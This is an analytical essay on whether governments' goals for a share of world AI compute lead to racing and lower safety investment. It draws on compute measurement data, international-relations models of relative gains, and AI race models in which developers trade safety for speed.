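# Goals for a Share of World AI Compute: Do They Drive Racing and Weaken Safety?

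## What it means to set an AI goal as a share of world compute

Compute is the computing power of the chips on which companies train and run AI systems. Governments now keep count of it, and some of them, along with companies and policy groups, set goals for how much they want to hold. Some goals are for a fixed amount, while others are relative, set as a fraction of the world's total or of a rival's. Under a relative goal, the amount a country must build depends on how much others build. The worry is that relative goals draw countries into a race and lead them to spend less on making the technology safe.

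An absolute target is a fixed amount, or a multiple of what a country already has. For example, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. A relative capacity target is a fraction or multiple of somebody else's capacity. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the United States could set its AI research effort at about twice China's. A share target is a relative capacity target expressed as a percentage of the world total, such as the 15% for Europe by 2031 in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI.

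A forecast of world compute converts a share target into an absolute amount. Europe 2031 expects the world's AI compute to grow from about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031, and 15% of that is about 55 GW. If the rest of the world builds more than expected, a country with a 15% target would have to build more than 55 GW to meet it, while a country with an absolute target of 55 GW would not.

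### The choice of unit

One of the two common units of compute is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can be lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method for China's stock of chips but warns against relying on raw operation counts alone.

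The other unit is the gigawatt, a billion watts of electrical power. Epoch AI adds up the rated maximum draw of the chips, while a whole data centre, with its servers and cooling, draws roughly twice as much. This difference cancels out of a share if everyone's compute is measured the same way, but a government that counted the full draw of its own data centres and only the chips in its rival's would overstate its share.

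China's share of world compute depends heavily on the unit used. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. These figures imply that a gigawatt of chips in China does about two-fifths of the computing of a gigawatt elsewhere. Europe 2031 still argues for gigawatts, because policymakers have to plan power grids and because Europe and the United States buy the same chips, so the unit hardly affects the comparison between them. That reasoning seems fair for a European target, but it would be poor for a target that compares the United States with China, since China could double its share in H100-equivalents through better chips without using more power.

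The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt also changes over time. OpenAI's compute roughly tripled in gigawatts, from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it more than quadrupled in H100-equivalents over the same period, from 386,000 to 1.7 million.

The most recent estimate of where the world's chips end up, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the United States at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, and China at about 18% by number of chips.

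China's share is 10% here but 5% above, probably partly because of smuggling. Europe 2031 takes its 5% figure from an ownership dataset that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025, or 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Including them would raise 5% to about 7.5%. The two estimates also differ in method and in the period they cover. A target set relative to China therefore has a baseline that is uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

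### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

A share also depends on what makes a chip "American" or "European", and one test is location. Epoch AI found that, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. The OECD's *AI Compute* project also goes by location, but it counts cloud regions, the sites from which big providers rent out computing to the public.

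Counting compute by owner gives a different distribution than counting it by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies commonly build abroad, so some of that compute is in other countries.

A share of compute can also be defined by who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese companies rent computing power in third countries from data centres that run on American chips. The US government could restrict this through conditions on its export licences, but historically it has not. Bresnick (2026),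 in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

None of the three tests amounts to government control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a firm has its headquarters from where the activity happens, and hold that neither connection alone puts a government in charge. Switzerland is an extreme case because its firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss soil account for only one. Hosting is also limited as a test, since a country that builds national data centres to escape American cloud companies still depends on American chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure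 projects.

Whether two targets conflict depends on whether each counts compute by location, ownership or use. A Microsoft data centre in Portugal counts towards Europe's share by location, America's by ownership and, if a Chinese firm rents it, China's by use. Europe could therefore meet a target of hosting 20% of the world's compute while America met a target of owning 85%, because some data centres would count towards both. Published figures sometimes mix these measures. Europe 2031 counts Europe's compute by location but takes China's from a dataset that counts it by owner.

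### The arithmetic of a share target

Suppose a country wants a share s of the world's compute, and all other countries together hold R. If the country holds C, its share is C/(C + R). Setting that equal to s and solving for C gives the amount it needs:

C = sR/(1 − s)

To hold a share s of world compute, a country must add s/(1 − s) gigawatts for every gigawatt that others add. This comes to 0.18 GW at a target of 15%, 1 GW at 50%, and 2.33 GW at 70%. The country therefore has to add more than others do only if its target is above half of the world total.

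A country with a share target has to keep buying more compute even if no other country has a target. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A country that wants to keep its share of sales has to increase its purchases at the same rate. Under the Europe 2031 forecast, 5% of world compute is 1.5 GW in early 2026 and 18.5 GW in 2031.

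Now let two countries have targets. Country A wants s1, Country B wants s2, and the rest of the world passively holds an amount Z. If A and B both succeed, Z makes up the remaining fraction, 1 − s1 − s2, of the total. The total is then Z/(1 − s1 − s2), and Country A needs

s1·Z/(1 − s1 − s2)

If Country A aims for 70% of world compute and Country B for 15%, the rest of the world's compute (Z = 50 GW) must be the remaining 15%. The total is then 333 GW, of which Country A needs 233 GW and Country B needs 50 GW. If Country B aims for 25% instead, the rest of the world's 50 GW must be 5% of the total. The total rises to 1,000 GW, of which Country A needs 700 GW and Country B needs 250 GW. Raising Country B's target by ten percentage points therefore triples the compute Country A needs to meet its unchanged 70% target.

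If Country B has no compute, Country A reaches its 70% target with 117 GW. Country B then needs 29 GW to reach its 15% target, which pushes Country A below 70%, so Country A expands to 185 GW. Country B then expands to 42 GW and Country A to 214 GW, and the steps keep shrinking until Country B settles at 50 GW and Country A at 233 GW. The steps shrink because each gigawatt Country A adds leads Country B to add 0.18 GW, which leads Country A to add only 0.41 GW more. If Country B's target were 25%, Country A would add 0.78 GW instead, and the steps would shrink much more slowly. As the sum of the two targets approaches 100%, this figure approaches 1 GW, and the amount each country needs grows without limit. If the targets add up to 100%, no amount of building can satisfy both as long as anyone else owns any compute.

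Targets set against a single rival can lead to an endless buildup even more easily than targets for a share of world compute, because the comparison leaves out countries that aren't racing. Suppose Country A wants twice as much compute as Country B. If Country B is content with half of Country A's compute, both can stop building. If Country B wants parity, both countries' compute doubles each round as each tries to meet its target.

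This accounting predicts how governments will behave only if they pursue their target shares at any price. By Phillips-Robins and colleagues' count, companies and governments are already putting almost $1 trillion into data centres in 2026. At some point a finance ministry would rather miss its target than triple its spending.

### If the supply of chips cannot grow

The formulas also assume that whoever wants more chips can get them, which is doubtful at present. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and Europe 2031 holds that the supply chain is already producing close to its maximum, regardless of where the chips go. If the world total is fixed, raising one country's share only moves chips there from elsewhere, and two targets that add up to more than 100% cannot both be met.

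In that case, any compute one side gains is lost by the others. Europe 2031 calculates that if Europe tripled its share, about nine percentage points would come from the American share and about 1.5 from China's. China would lose less because it is separating its hardware from the West's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, likewise argues that when production cannot expand, every chip sold to China is one fewer for customers in the United States and elsewhere.

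The supply of compute is less fixed over longer periods. The tightest constraint in the Europe 2031 forecast is EUV lithography, the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 of them should exist by 2031, enough in theory for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. The forecast's own figure is 370 GW, after allowing for other bottlenecks and for chips with other uses. Governments that bid against each other could turn part of that difference into AI compute, though Epoch AI thinks that, at today's level of spending, a general acceleration would take dramatic economic changes. Faster access to electricity could also increase supply. Where finished chips would otherwise wait for a grid connection, a country that offers power sooner adds to the compute the world has running. For a target a year or two away, it seems better to treat supply as fixed. For 2031 or later,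 supply is probably somewhere between fixed and fully responsive to demand.

### Four links from a target to weaker safety

The claim under test is a chain with four links:

1. A government or company adopts a goal for its share of compute, with money or rules behind it.
2. Rivals respond to the goal, by building more themselves or by holding back chips.
3. AI development speeds up as a result.
4. Safety investment falls, meaning the money, compute, staff or time that goes into lowering the risk of harm.

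Each link can fail while the others hold. A percentage in a think tank's scenario is not a policy, and governments often don't carry out the policies they declare. CNAS finds a substantial gap between what governments say about AI sovereignty and what they spend, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment.

Rivals may ignore a goal that they do not find threatening, or may already be building as fast as they can for other reasons. International relations scholars have long debated how much states care about relative gains, meaning a partner's gains compared with their own. Companies can also race for customers without any national target, so a race alone is not evidence that a target caused it.

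A goal for a share of world compute cannot speed up the buildout if supply is fixed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who advocate a relative goal, want democracies to stay ahead through "a shift in relative progress" and say that they do not need the whole buildout to accelerate. But their main advice is to give data centres faster permits and grid connections, and it is hard to see how several countries could follow it without bringing some compute into service earlier.

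A large share of world compute may make it easier for a country to be cautious. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in compute at about nine to one and argues that the United States therefore has room to run its most advanced AI research below full speed. By his rough figures, a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research 1.9 times as fast, and it could use part of that margin for safety and security. Slowing down need not reduce the country's share, because a share target covers the chips a country holds, not how it uses them. But Parrack assumes that slowing down is desirable and considers only whether the United States has room to do it, and a government that has room may still prefer to keep its lead.

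## The relative gains debate and its formal models

Whether rivals respond to a country's goal for its share of world compute depends on how much governments mind each other's gains. Scholars of international relations debated this from the late 1970s to the late 1990s, mostly in the context of trade and alliances. Their models show how strong the concern must be to stop two governments from cooperating. The models apply to compute with little change.

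### Who gains more

Kenneth Waltz, the leading figure in neorealism, set out the problem in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states to protect them from one another, a condition the field calls anarchy. An insecure state considering a deal therefore has to ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both sides will gain. If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use the difference to damage or destroy the other. This risk matters even if neither side intends harm, because each is uncertain what the other will want later.

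Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, started from similar premises but was more hopeful. He asked whether the rich countries could keep cooperating once the United States no longer dominated the world economy. He distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each government's selfish policy happens to suit the others. Governments cooperate when their policies would otherwise clash and they adjust them to one another's wishes. Keohane argued that they can do this without a dominant power if they share enough interests, and that international regimes (agreed principles, rules and procedures) make it easier. Because regimes are easier to maintain than to create, those the United States had set up could outlast its dominance.

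On this view the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, quotes a 1995 passage in which Keohane and Lisa Martin say that institutions provide information, make agreements easier to reach, make commitments more credible and support reciprocity. A government that can see its partner cheat, and expects to deal with it again, can withhold its own cooperation in return.

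Keohane accepted that relative gains matter, but only in special cases. He wrote that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may then resist even a deal that benefits everyone if it helps others more. A share of world compute seems to be a positional good, because one country's share falls whenever another country's holdings grow.

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that preventing cheating does nothing about the gap. Two states can keep an agreement perfectly and one of them can still fall behind. He described states as "defensive positionalists": some want to get ahead of others, but all of them fear that others will get ahead. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

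U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to gaps. Grieco held that k is higher towards an adversary than towards an ally, but above zero even among allies. He compared it to the "defense coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state believes it must match a rival's weapons.

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) applies Grieco's formula to a deal that gives a state 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts. Grieco also stated his claim in words, as a rule that a state will decline a deal if its partner gains more. Under that rule, the state refuses. The formula is more sensible because it lets a large enough gain outweigh a gap.

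Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that faces destruction by an enemy will join an ally even if the ally gains far more from the alliance. V and W must therefore measure the change from what each side would have without a deal, which for a state in decline may be less than it has today.

Grieco also identified predictions on which the two schools differ. Liberal institutionalists such as Keohane expect a small group to cooperate more easily, because its members can watch one another. Realists expect cooperation to be easier with more partners, because unequal gains become less likely. The schools also disagree about benefits that spread from one field to another, such as from industry to the military. Liberals think these benefits make a deal more attractive, while realists think they make it more dangerous. AI chips are an obvious example, since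 banks and armies can use the same hardware.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

Both schools relied on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. For example, if two countries both keep an agreement, each gets 3. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

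In a single round, both countries cheat. If the game repeats, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats, and the threat deters cheating if the countries care enough about the future. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If δ is 0.5, a country values a payoff next round half as much as the same payoff now.

To bring in relative gains, let each country subtract r times the other's payoff from its own.

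| Outcome for a country | Own payoff | Payoff after subtracting r times the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3 | 3 − 3r |
| It cheats alone | 5 | 5 |
| Both cheat | 1 | 1 − r |
| The other cheats alone | 0 | −5r |

Keeping the agreement for ever is worth (3 − 3r)/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings 5 once and 1 − r in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ(1 − r)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

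δ ≥ (2 + 3r)/(4 + r)

If neither country cares about the other's payoff (r = 0), the patience (δ) they need is 0.5. It rises to 0.65 at r = 0.25, to 0.78 at r = 0.5 and to 0.89 at r = 0.75. If δ is read as the chance that the two will meet for another round, they need to expect 2 rounds in all at r = 0, 4.5 at r = 0.5 and 9.5 at r = 0.75. The required patience reaches 1 only at r = 1, where the game is zero-sum. Mutual cooperation and mutual cheating are then both worth nothing, so there is no benefit to protect. A moderate concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder, but countries that expect a long relationship can still cooperate.

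In this game the agreement itself creates no gap, because both countries get 3. Concern for relative gains makes cooperation harder because cheating opens a gap of 5. Monitoring, Keohane's remedy, therefore still helps here, even on Grieco's assumptions about what states want. If inspectors catch a cheat early, so that it gets only 4 and its victim gets 1, the patience required for cooperation becomes (1 + 2r)/3. At r = 0.5, that is 0.67 instead of 0.78.

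Grieco's formula is the same thing on a different scale, with r = k/(1 + k). A k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5, and r stays below 1 for any finite k. But his argument was mainly about unequal deals, where it is stronger. If keeping the agreement gives one country 3 and its partner 4, the first country needs a patience of (2 + 6k)/(4 + 5k). At k = 1 that is 0.89, compared with 0.78 for an equal deal. At k = 2 it reaches 1, and beyond that the first country would prefer no agreement.

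### The sensitivity that a share target implies

Nobody has measured r for a real government, but a share target implies a value for it if the government cares about nothing else. To keep a share s of world compute, a country has to add s/(1 − s) gigawatts for every gigawatt that others add. In a deal, it therefore counts each gigawatt its partner gains as a loss of s/(1 − s) gigawatts. This ratio is its r, which is 0.18 for a target of 15%, 1 for 50% and 2.33 for 70%.

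In the repeated dilemma, a country with a 15% target needs a patience of 0.61 to cooperate on equal terms, slightly more than the 0.5 that a country with no target needs. A country with a 50% target cannot cooperate on equal terms no matter how patient it is, and a country with a 70% target does worse under an equal deal than under no deal.

Unequal deals may still suit both sides. A country with a 70% target accepts a deal if its partner gains no more than 0.43 GW for each gigawatt it gains itself. A partner with a 15% target accepts if it gains at least 0.18 GW for each gigawatt the first country gains. Any split between those figures satisfies both, but reduces the rest of the world's share. The range narrows as the combined targets approach 100%, where the only acceptable split is the one that keeps both shares unchanged. The Open University's *China and the USA*, a course on the two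 countries' relations, describes the same outcome, in which states that look only at relative capabilities will agree only to changes that preserve their existing positions.

A target of twice one rival's compute implies an r of 2 towards that rival, because the country counts each gigawatt the rival gains as a loss of two gigawatts of its own.

Real governments also want cheaper services, tax revenue and new medicines from AI, so their true r is probably lower than their targets imply. An official target may also be a round number that the finance ministry doesn't take very seriously. Still, the calculation shows that two share targets can differ greatly in how hostile they make a country to other countries' gains. A hypothetical American target of 70% implies an r thirteen times as large as the one implied by Europe's 15% target.

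### More than two states

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) argued that Waltz's question of who gains more matters most when there are only two states. He showed that relative gains have a weaker effect on cooperation when there are more states. He concluded that concern about relative gains cannot sustain the realist case against cooperation, though it may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are central.

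A simple version of the argument starts from a state that compares itself with the average of all the others. Let there be n states, and let two of them make a deal that gives one V and the other W. The rest get nothing, so the average gain of the first state's n − 1 rivals is W/(n − 1). Even if the state cares only about its position relative to that average, the deal is worth

V − W/(n − 1)

With two states, this is V − W, so the first state refuses any deal that gives its partner more. With three, it refuses only if the partner gains more than twice as much, and with ten, only if the partner gains more than nine times as much. The sensitivity r in the repeated dilemma is 1/(n − 1), so the patience required for cooperation falls quickly as n grows.

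| Number of states | r for a state that cares only about relative position | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

Share targets give the same figures when all countries are the same size. Each of n equal countries holds a share s = 1/n, so s/(1 − s) equals 1/(n − 1).

With several states, a concern for relative gains can be a reason to cooperate. If A and B make a deal that gives each of them 3 units, both move ahead of C, which then has a motive to join them or find its own partner. A state that stays out of every deal because its partners might gain more will fall behind all those would-be partners.

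Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. In one such game, each side gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a side that cheats on a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each side then wants to cooperate as long as the other does. If each side subtracts r times the other's payoff from its own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 5 − 5r and cheating on one is worth 3, so cooperation remains the better choice in a single round until r exceeds 0.4. Safety research that protects both countries from an accident might have this form, while an agreement to stop buying chips probably would not.

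Grieco replied in a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed Snidal to avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis and added a second proof, meant to show that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

The simple version above is weak because it averages over the other states. A state that fears one rival in particular does not feel safer because eight harmless countries exist. If it puts a weight w on that rival and divides the remaining weight among the others, then r in its dealings with the rival is w, however many states there are. This matters for compute because an American official is likely to watch China rather than an average of everyone else. Snidal's result seems to apply well to Europe, the Gulf states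 and Japan, but poorly to dealings between Washington and Beijing.

### When force is cheap

Robert Powell's 1991 article *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* drops the assumption that states value relative gains. In his model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gains more from cooperation may later be able to use force against its partner. Cooperation breaks down if the losses from fighting are low enough to make force a real option, but the same states cooperate despite unequal gains if those losses are high.

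A small example shows how this can happen. In the first of two periods, countries A and B can make a deal that gives A 3 and B 4, or make no deal and get 1 each. In the second period each gets 5, unless the country that gained more in the first period attacks. In this example an attack always succeeds, and the attacker takes the other country's 5 but loses c by attacking.

If the cost of war, c, is 6, B will not attack, because war would cost it more than it would gain. A gets 3 + 5 = 8 with the deal and 1 + 5 = 6 without it, so it accepts. If c is 2, B will attack if A accepts the deal, leaving A with 3, so A refuses and keeps its 6. In both cases A wants as much as possible for itself, and only the cost of war differs, though an observer might conclude that A had become more sensitive to relative gains.

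*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* draws on Powell to argue that realists and liberals were debating which preferences to assume, which evidence about behaviour could not settle. In a 1994 review, Powell added that the two sides had confused cause and effect. How much a state cares about relative gains depends on how threatened it is, so a theory that starts by fixing k leaves the hard part unexplained.

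The same blog post discusses a more radical objection from R. Harrison Wagner, another political scientist. Wagner holds that all gains are relative, because whatever two states bargain over, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other. The post's example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that favoured China. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed does not change how the two divided the land. Wagner's argument is true of the division, but it leaves out why the two states agreed. Both may prefer a settled border to another war, and they can share that benefit while they compete over the line.

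In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. A state might fear, for instance, that a partner who pulls ahead will dictate the terms of later agreements without threatening war. That fear seems relevant to AI, where a country with most of the compute could set prices, standards and conditions of access. But Powell's account is more useful for explaining why the concern should vary between pairs of countries, and why Canada, for example, has long lived with larger gains by the United States.

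### Arming in reply

Waltz and Powell both consider a partner that turns its gains into weapons. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, pointed out that both states gain from trade, and each can use part of its gain to match the other's arms spending. A state that has some of its gain left after doing so is better off than it would be without trade.

Suppose the partner gains W and spends a fraction m of it on arms, and the first state has to match every unit. The first state still has something left over as long as its own gain V is greater than mW. If the partner spends 5% of its gain on arms, the partner could gain up to twenty times as much as the first state before the first state would prefer no trade. Morrow concluded that concern over relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals, unless the division is very unequal or the military takes a large part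 of the gain. *The Relative Gains Problem*, a Game Theory 101 teaching page, emphasizes the exception, in which states facing extremely bad terms would rather not trade because the imbalance would hurt their military position later.

In later models, trade can either increase or reduce arming. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) consider countries that dispute a resource such as land, oil or water. Depending on world prices, free trade can raise the resource's value so much that the extra arms spending exceeds the gains from trade. The countries may trade anyway, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the global economy*, find that trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm, because arming affects the prices at which they trade with each other. Whether trade makes rivals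 arm more or less therefore depends partly on whether they trade with each other or with third countries.

AI chips fit Morrow's argument less well than ordinary goods do. A country that sells more cars has to tax the profits and build tanks before its rival needs to worry. But a data centre can switch from commercial to military work with no new construction, so a cautious rival might treat all of it as a military gain. In the formula, m is then close to 1 and the condition becomes V > W, which is Waltz's question again. Morrow's argument also requires the other state to be able to respond. If chips are scarce, a country that falls behind in compute cannot easily buy more, although it could spend the money on other weapons or on sabotage. Morrow's point probably holds best over several years, once new chip factories have had time to open.

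### Tests on trade

Grieco argued in a 1988 article that realism, the theory he defended, should be tested where its opponents expected to do well, such as in economic relations among rich countries. He chose such a case for the first major test, his book *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), which examined how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes on non-tariff barriers that they had agreed in the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks that ended in 1979. The subjects of the codes included government purchasing, technical standards, subsidies and customs valuation.

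The same few large players dealt with each other year after year under every code, so the conditions that liberals consider favourable were much the same for all of them. Yet some codes worked well and others badly. Grieco attributed much of the trouble, notably over government purchasing and technical standards, to European fears that the Americans would gain more.

His evidence shows that governments care how gains are divided, even among allies, but it is weaker on why they care. A European telephone company that wanted to keep its state contracts would also have complained that American firms stood to gain more. Keohane had already noted that industries hurt by trade press their governments for protection. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) argued that the earlier tests in general failed to separate policies meant to protect security from those meant to protect prosperity, and so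 exaggerated the role of relative gains. Michael Mastanduno's 1991 study of American responses to Japanese technology found a mixed record.

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield's *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993) argued that trade makes a partner richer and frees resources that it can put into its military. This benefits a country if the partner is an ally but endangers it if the partner is an adversary, so the paper predicted that allies would trade more with each other. Gowa and Mansfield tested this with statistics rather than case studies, using trade between pairs of major powers over an 80-year period beginning in 1905. Alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and the effect was stronger when two powers dominated the world than when several did.

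This is the pattern we would expect from Snidal's and Powell's models, and it rests on far more data than Grieco's study. But the period includes only one era with two dominant powers, the Cold War, when the United States also gave its allies aid, open markets and a common set of trade rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the number of great powers and how much from American policy. Countries that get along well are also more likely both to trade and to form alliances.

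Liberman studied two pairs of countries that later went to war, Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second. If fear of a partner's gains ever stops trade, it should have done so in these cases. He found that relative economic gains were not very important in either. He argues that when there are several great powers, a state gains little security by cutting trade with one of them, because alliances shift and a rival may later become a partner. He adds that the countries that threaten each other most tend to have small relative gains from trade, and that a government has to consider whether economic conflict will make a rival more dangerous.

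The American embargo on Japan in 1941 fits this account fairly well, since it followed Japan's advance into Indochina rather than a discovery that Japan was gaining more from trade. The British case is troubling because Britain kept trading with Germany while the two raced to build battleships. Two countries can therefore cooperate in one field while racing in another, so calm trade in consumer goods would be poor evidence that the United States and China are not racing for compute.

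Liberman also predicted that security fears over relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. American controls on chip exports to China are a clear exception. His theory assumes that there are several great powers, so the controls do not refute it, but they suggest that there are fewer great powers in AI compute than he expected.

### Conditions for cooperation

The models and tests point to four conditions under which governments cooperate although each minds the other's gains.

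The first is the number of rivals. Cooperation is easier when a state compares itself with many others than with just one. For compute, the number of rivals that matter depends partly on how a government words its goal. If the target is 15% of the world total, a gain by any other country slightly raises the amount of compute the government needs. If the target is twice one rival's compute, each unit that rival gains raises the amount needed by two units, and other countries' gains have no effect.

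It also matters how much harm a state would suffer by going to war or, more broadly, by using a lead to coerce the other side. Two nuclear powers should in theory be able to tolerate large gaps in compute, because neither could attack the other without suffering unacceptable damage. That tolerance would shrink if either came to believe that AI could disable the other's nuclear forces or defences. Some models of AI races include a parameter for enmity between competitors.

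For relative gains to matter, the existing gap in capabilities has to be small compared with what the weaker side gains. Lieshout argues that a large gap makes states less sensitive to differences in new gains, which is one reason a country far ahead might not worry much about a rival's purchases. The United States currently has such a lead in compute. But a government that has set a target for its lead has committed itself to caring about any fall in it, even one that leaves it well ahead.

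Finally, states can compensate one another. In the unequal version of the repeated dilemma, where one country gets 3 and its partner 4, a payment of 0.5 from the partner gives both 3.5. At k = 1, this lowers the patience the first country needs from 0.89 to 0.72. In the example where fighting causes only small losses, the same payment leaves neither country ahead, so A can safely accept the deal. B still gets 8.5 in total, compared with 6 without a deal.

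Grieco's article cites several such payments from European history. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join the European Monetary System, which began in 1979. Norway became more favorable to a Nordic economic union in the late 1960s partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry. An earlier European plan for monetary union broke down in the 1970s, when Britain, France, Ireland and Italy concluded that they were carrying too much of the burden and West Germany was gaining too much.

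All of these payments were between friendly governments, and most were in money. Money works less well for a country with a compute target, because it raises the country's share only if there are chips to buy. While chips are scarce, the partner would have to hand over some of its own or rent them out on terms the country trusts.

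## How AI race models connect competition for position with safety

Models of relative gains explain when governments refuse a deal, but they leave out safety. Models of AI races include it by letting each competitor choose between moving faster and taking more care. In most of them, coming first brings a reward, and a disaster hurts everyone, whoever causes it. A goal for a share of world compute would matter in these models if it changed the reward for coming first or competitors' means of achieving it.

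### Teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

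A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk that its AI fails, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost, ε/n, gives

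s = µ/(en)

and a probability of disaster of 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Teams take less care when they have more rivals or more enmity. They take more care when µ is high, because cutting corners then does little to decide who wins.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
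|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. This is the highest level that still keeps the runner-up from trying to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6. The result formalizes the policy argument that a lead lets a team be safer.

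More teams usually mean more danger. But when each team knows only its own capability, µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The finding about information has not held up well in later models. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects, since states may learn that their capabilities are either far apart or close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises an earlier version of that work as showing that openness lowers risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

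Enmity acts as a weight on relative gains. Suppose that a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and b to its only rival, and that each team subtracts r times the other's payoff from its own, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above. The winner then gets 1 − rb and the loser gets b − r. Dividing both by the winner's payoff, to match the scale of the model, gives

e = (1 − b)(1 + r)/(1 − rb)

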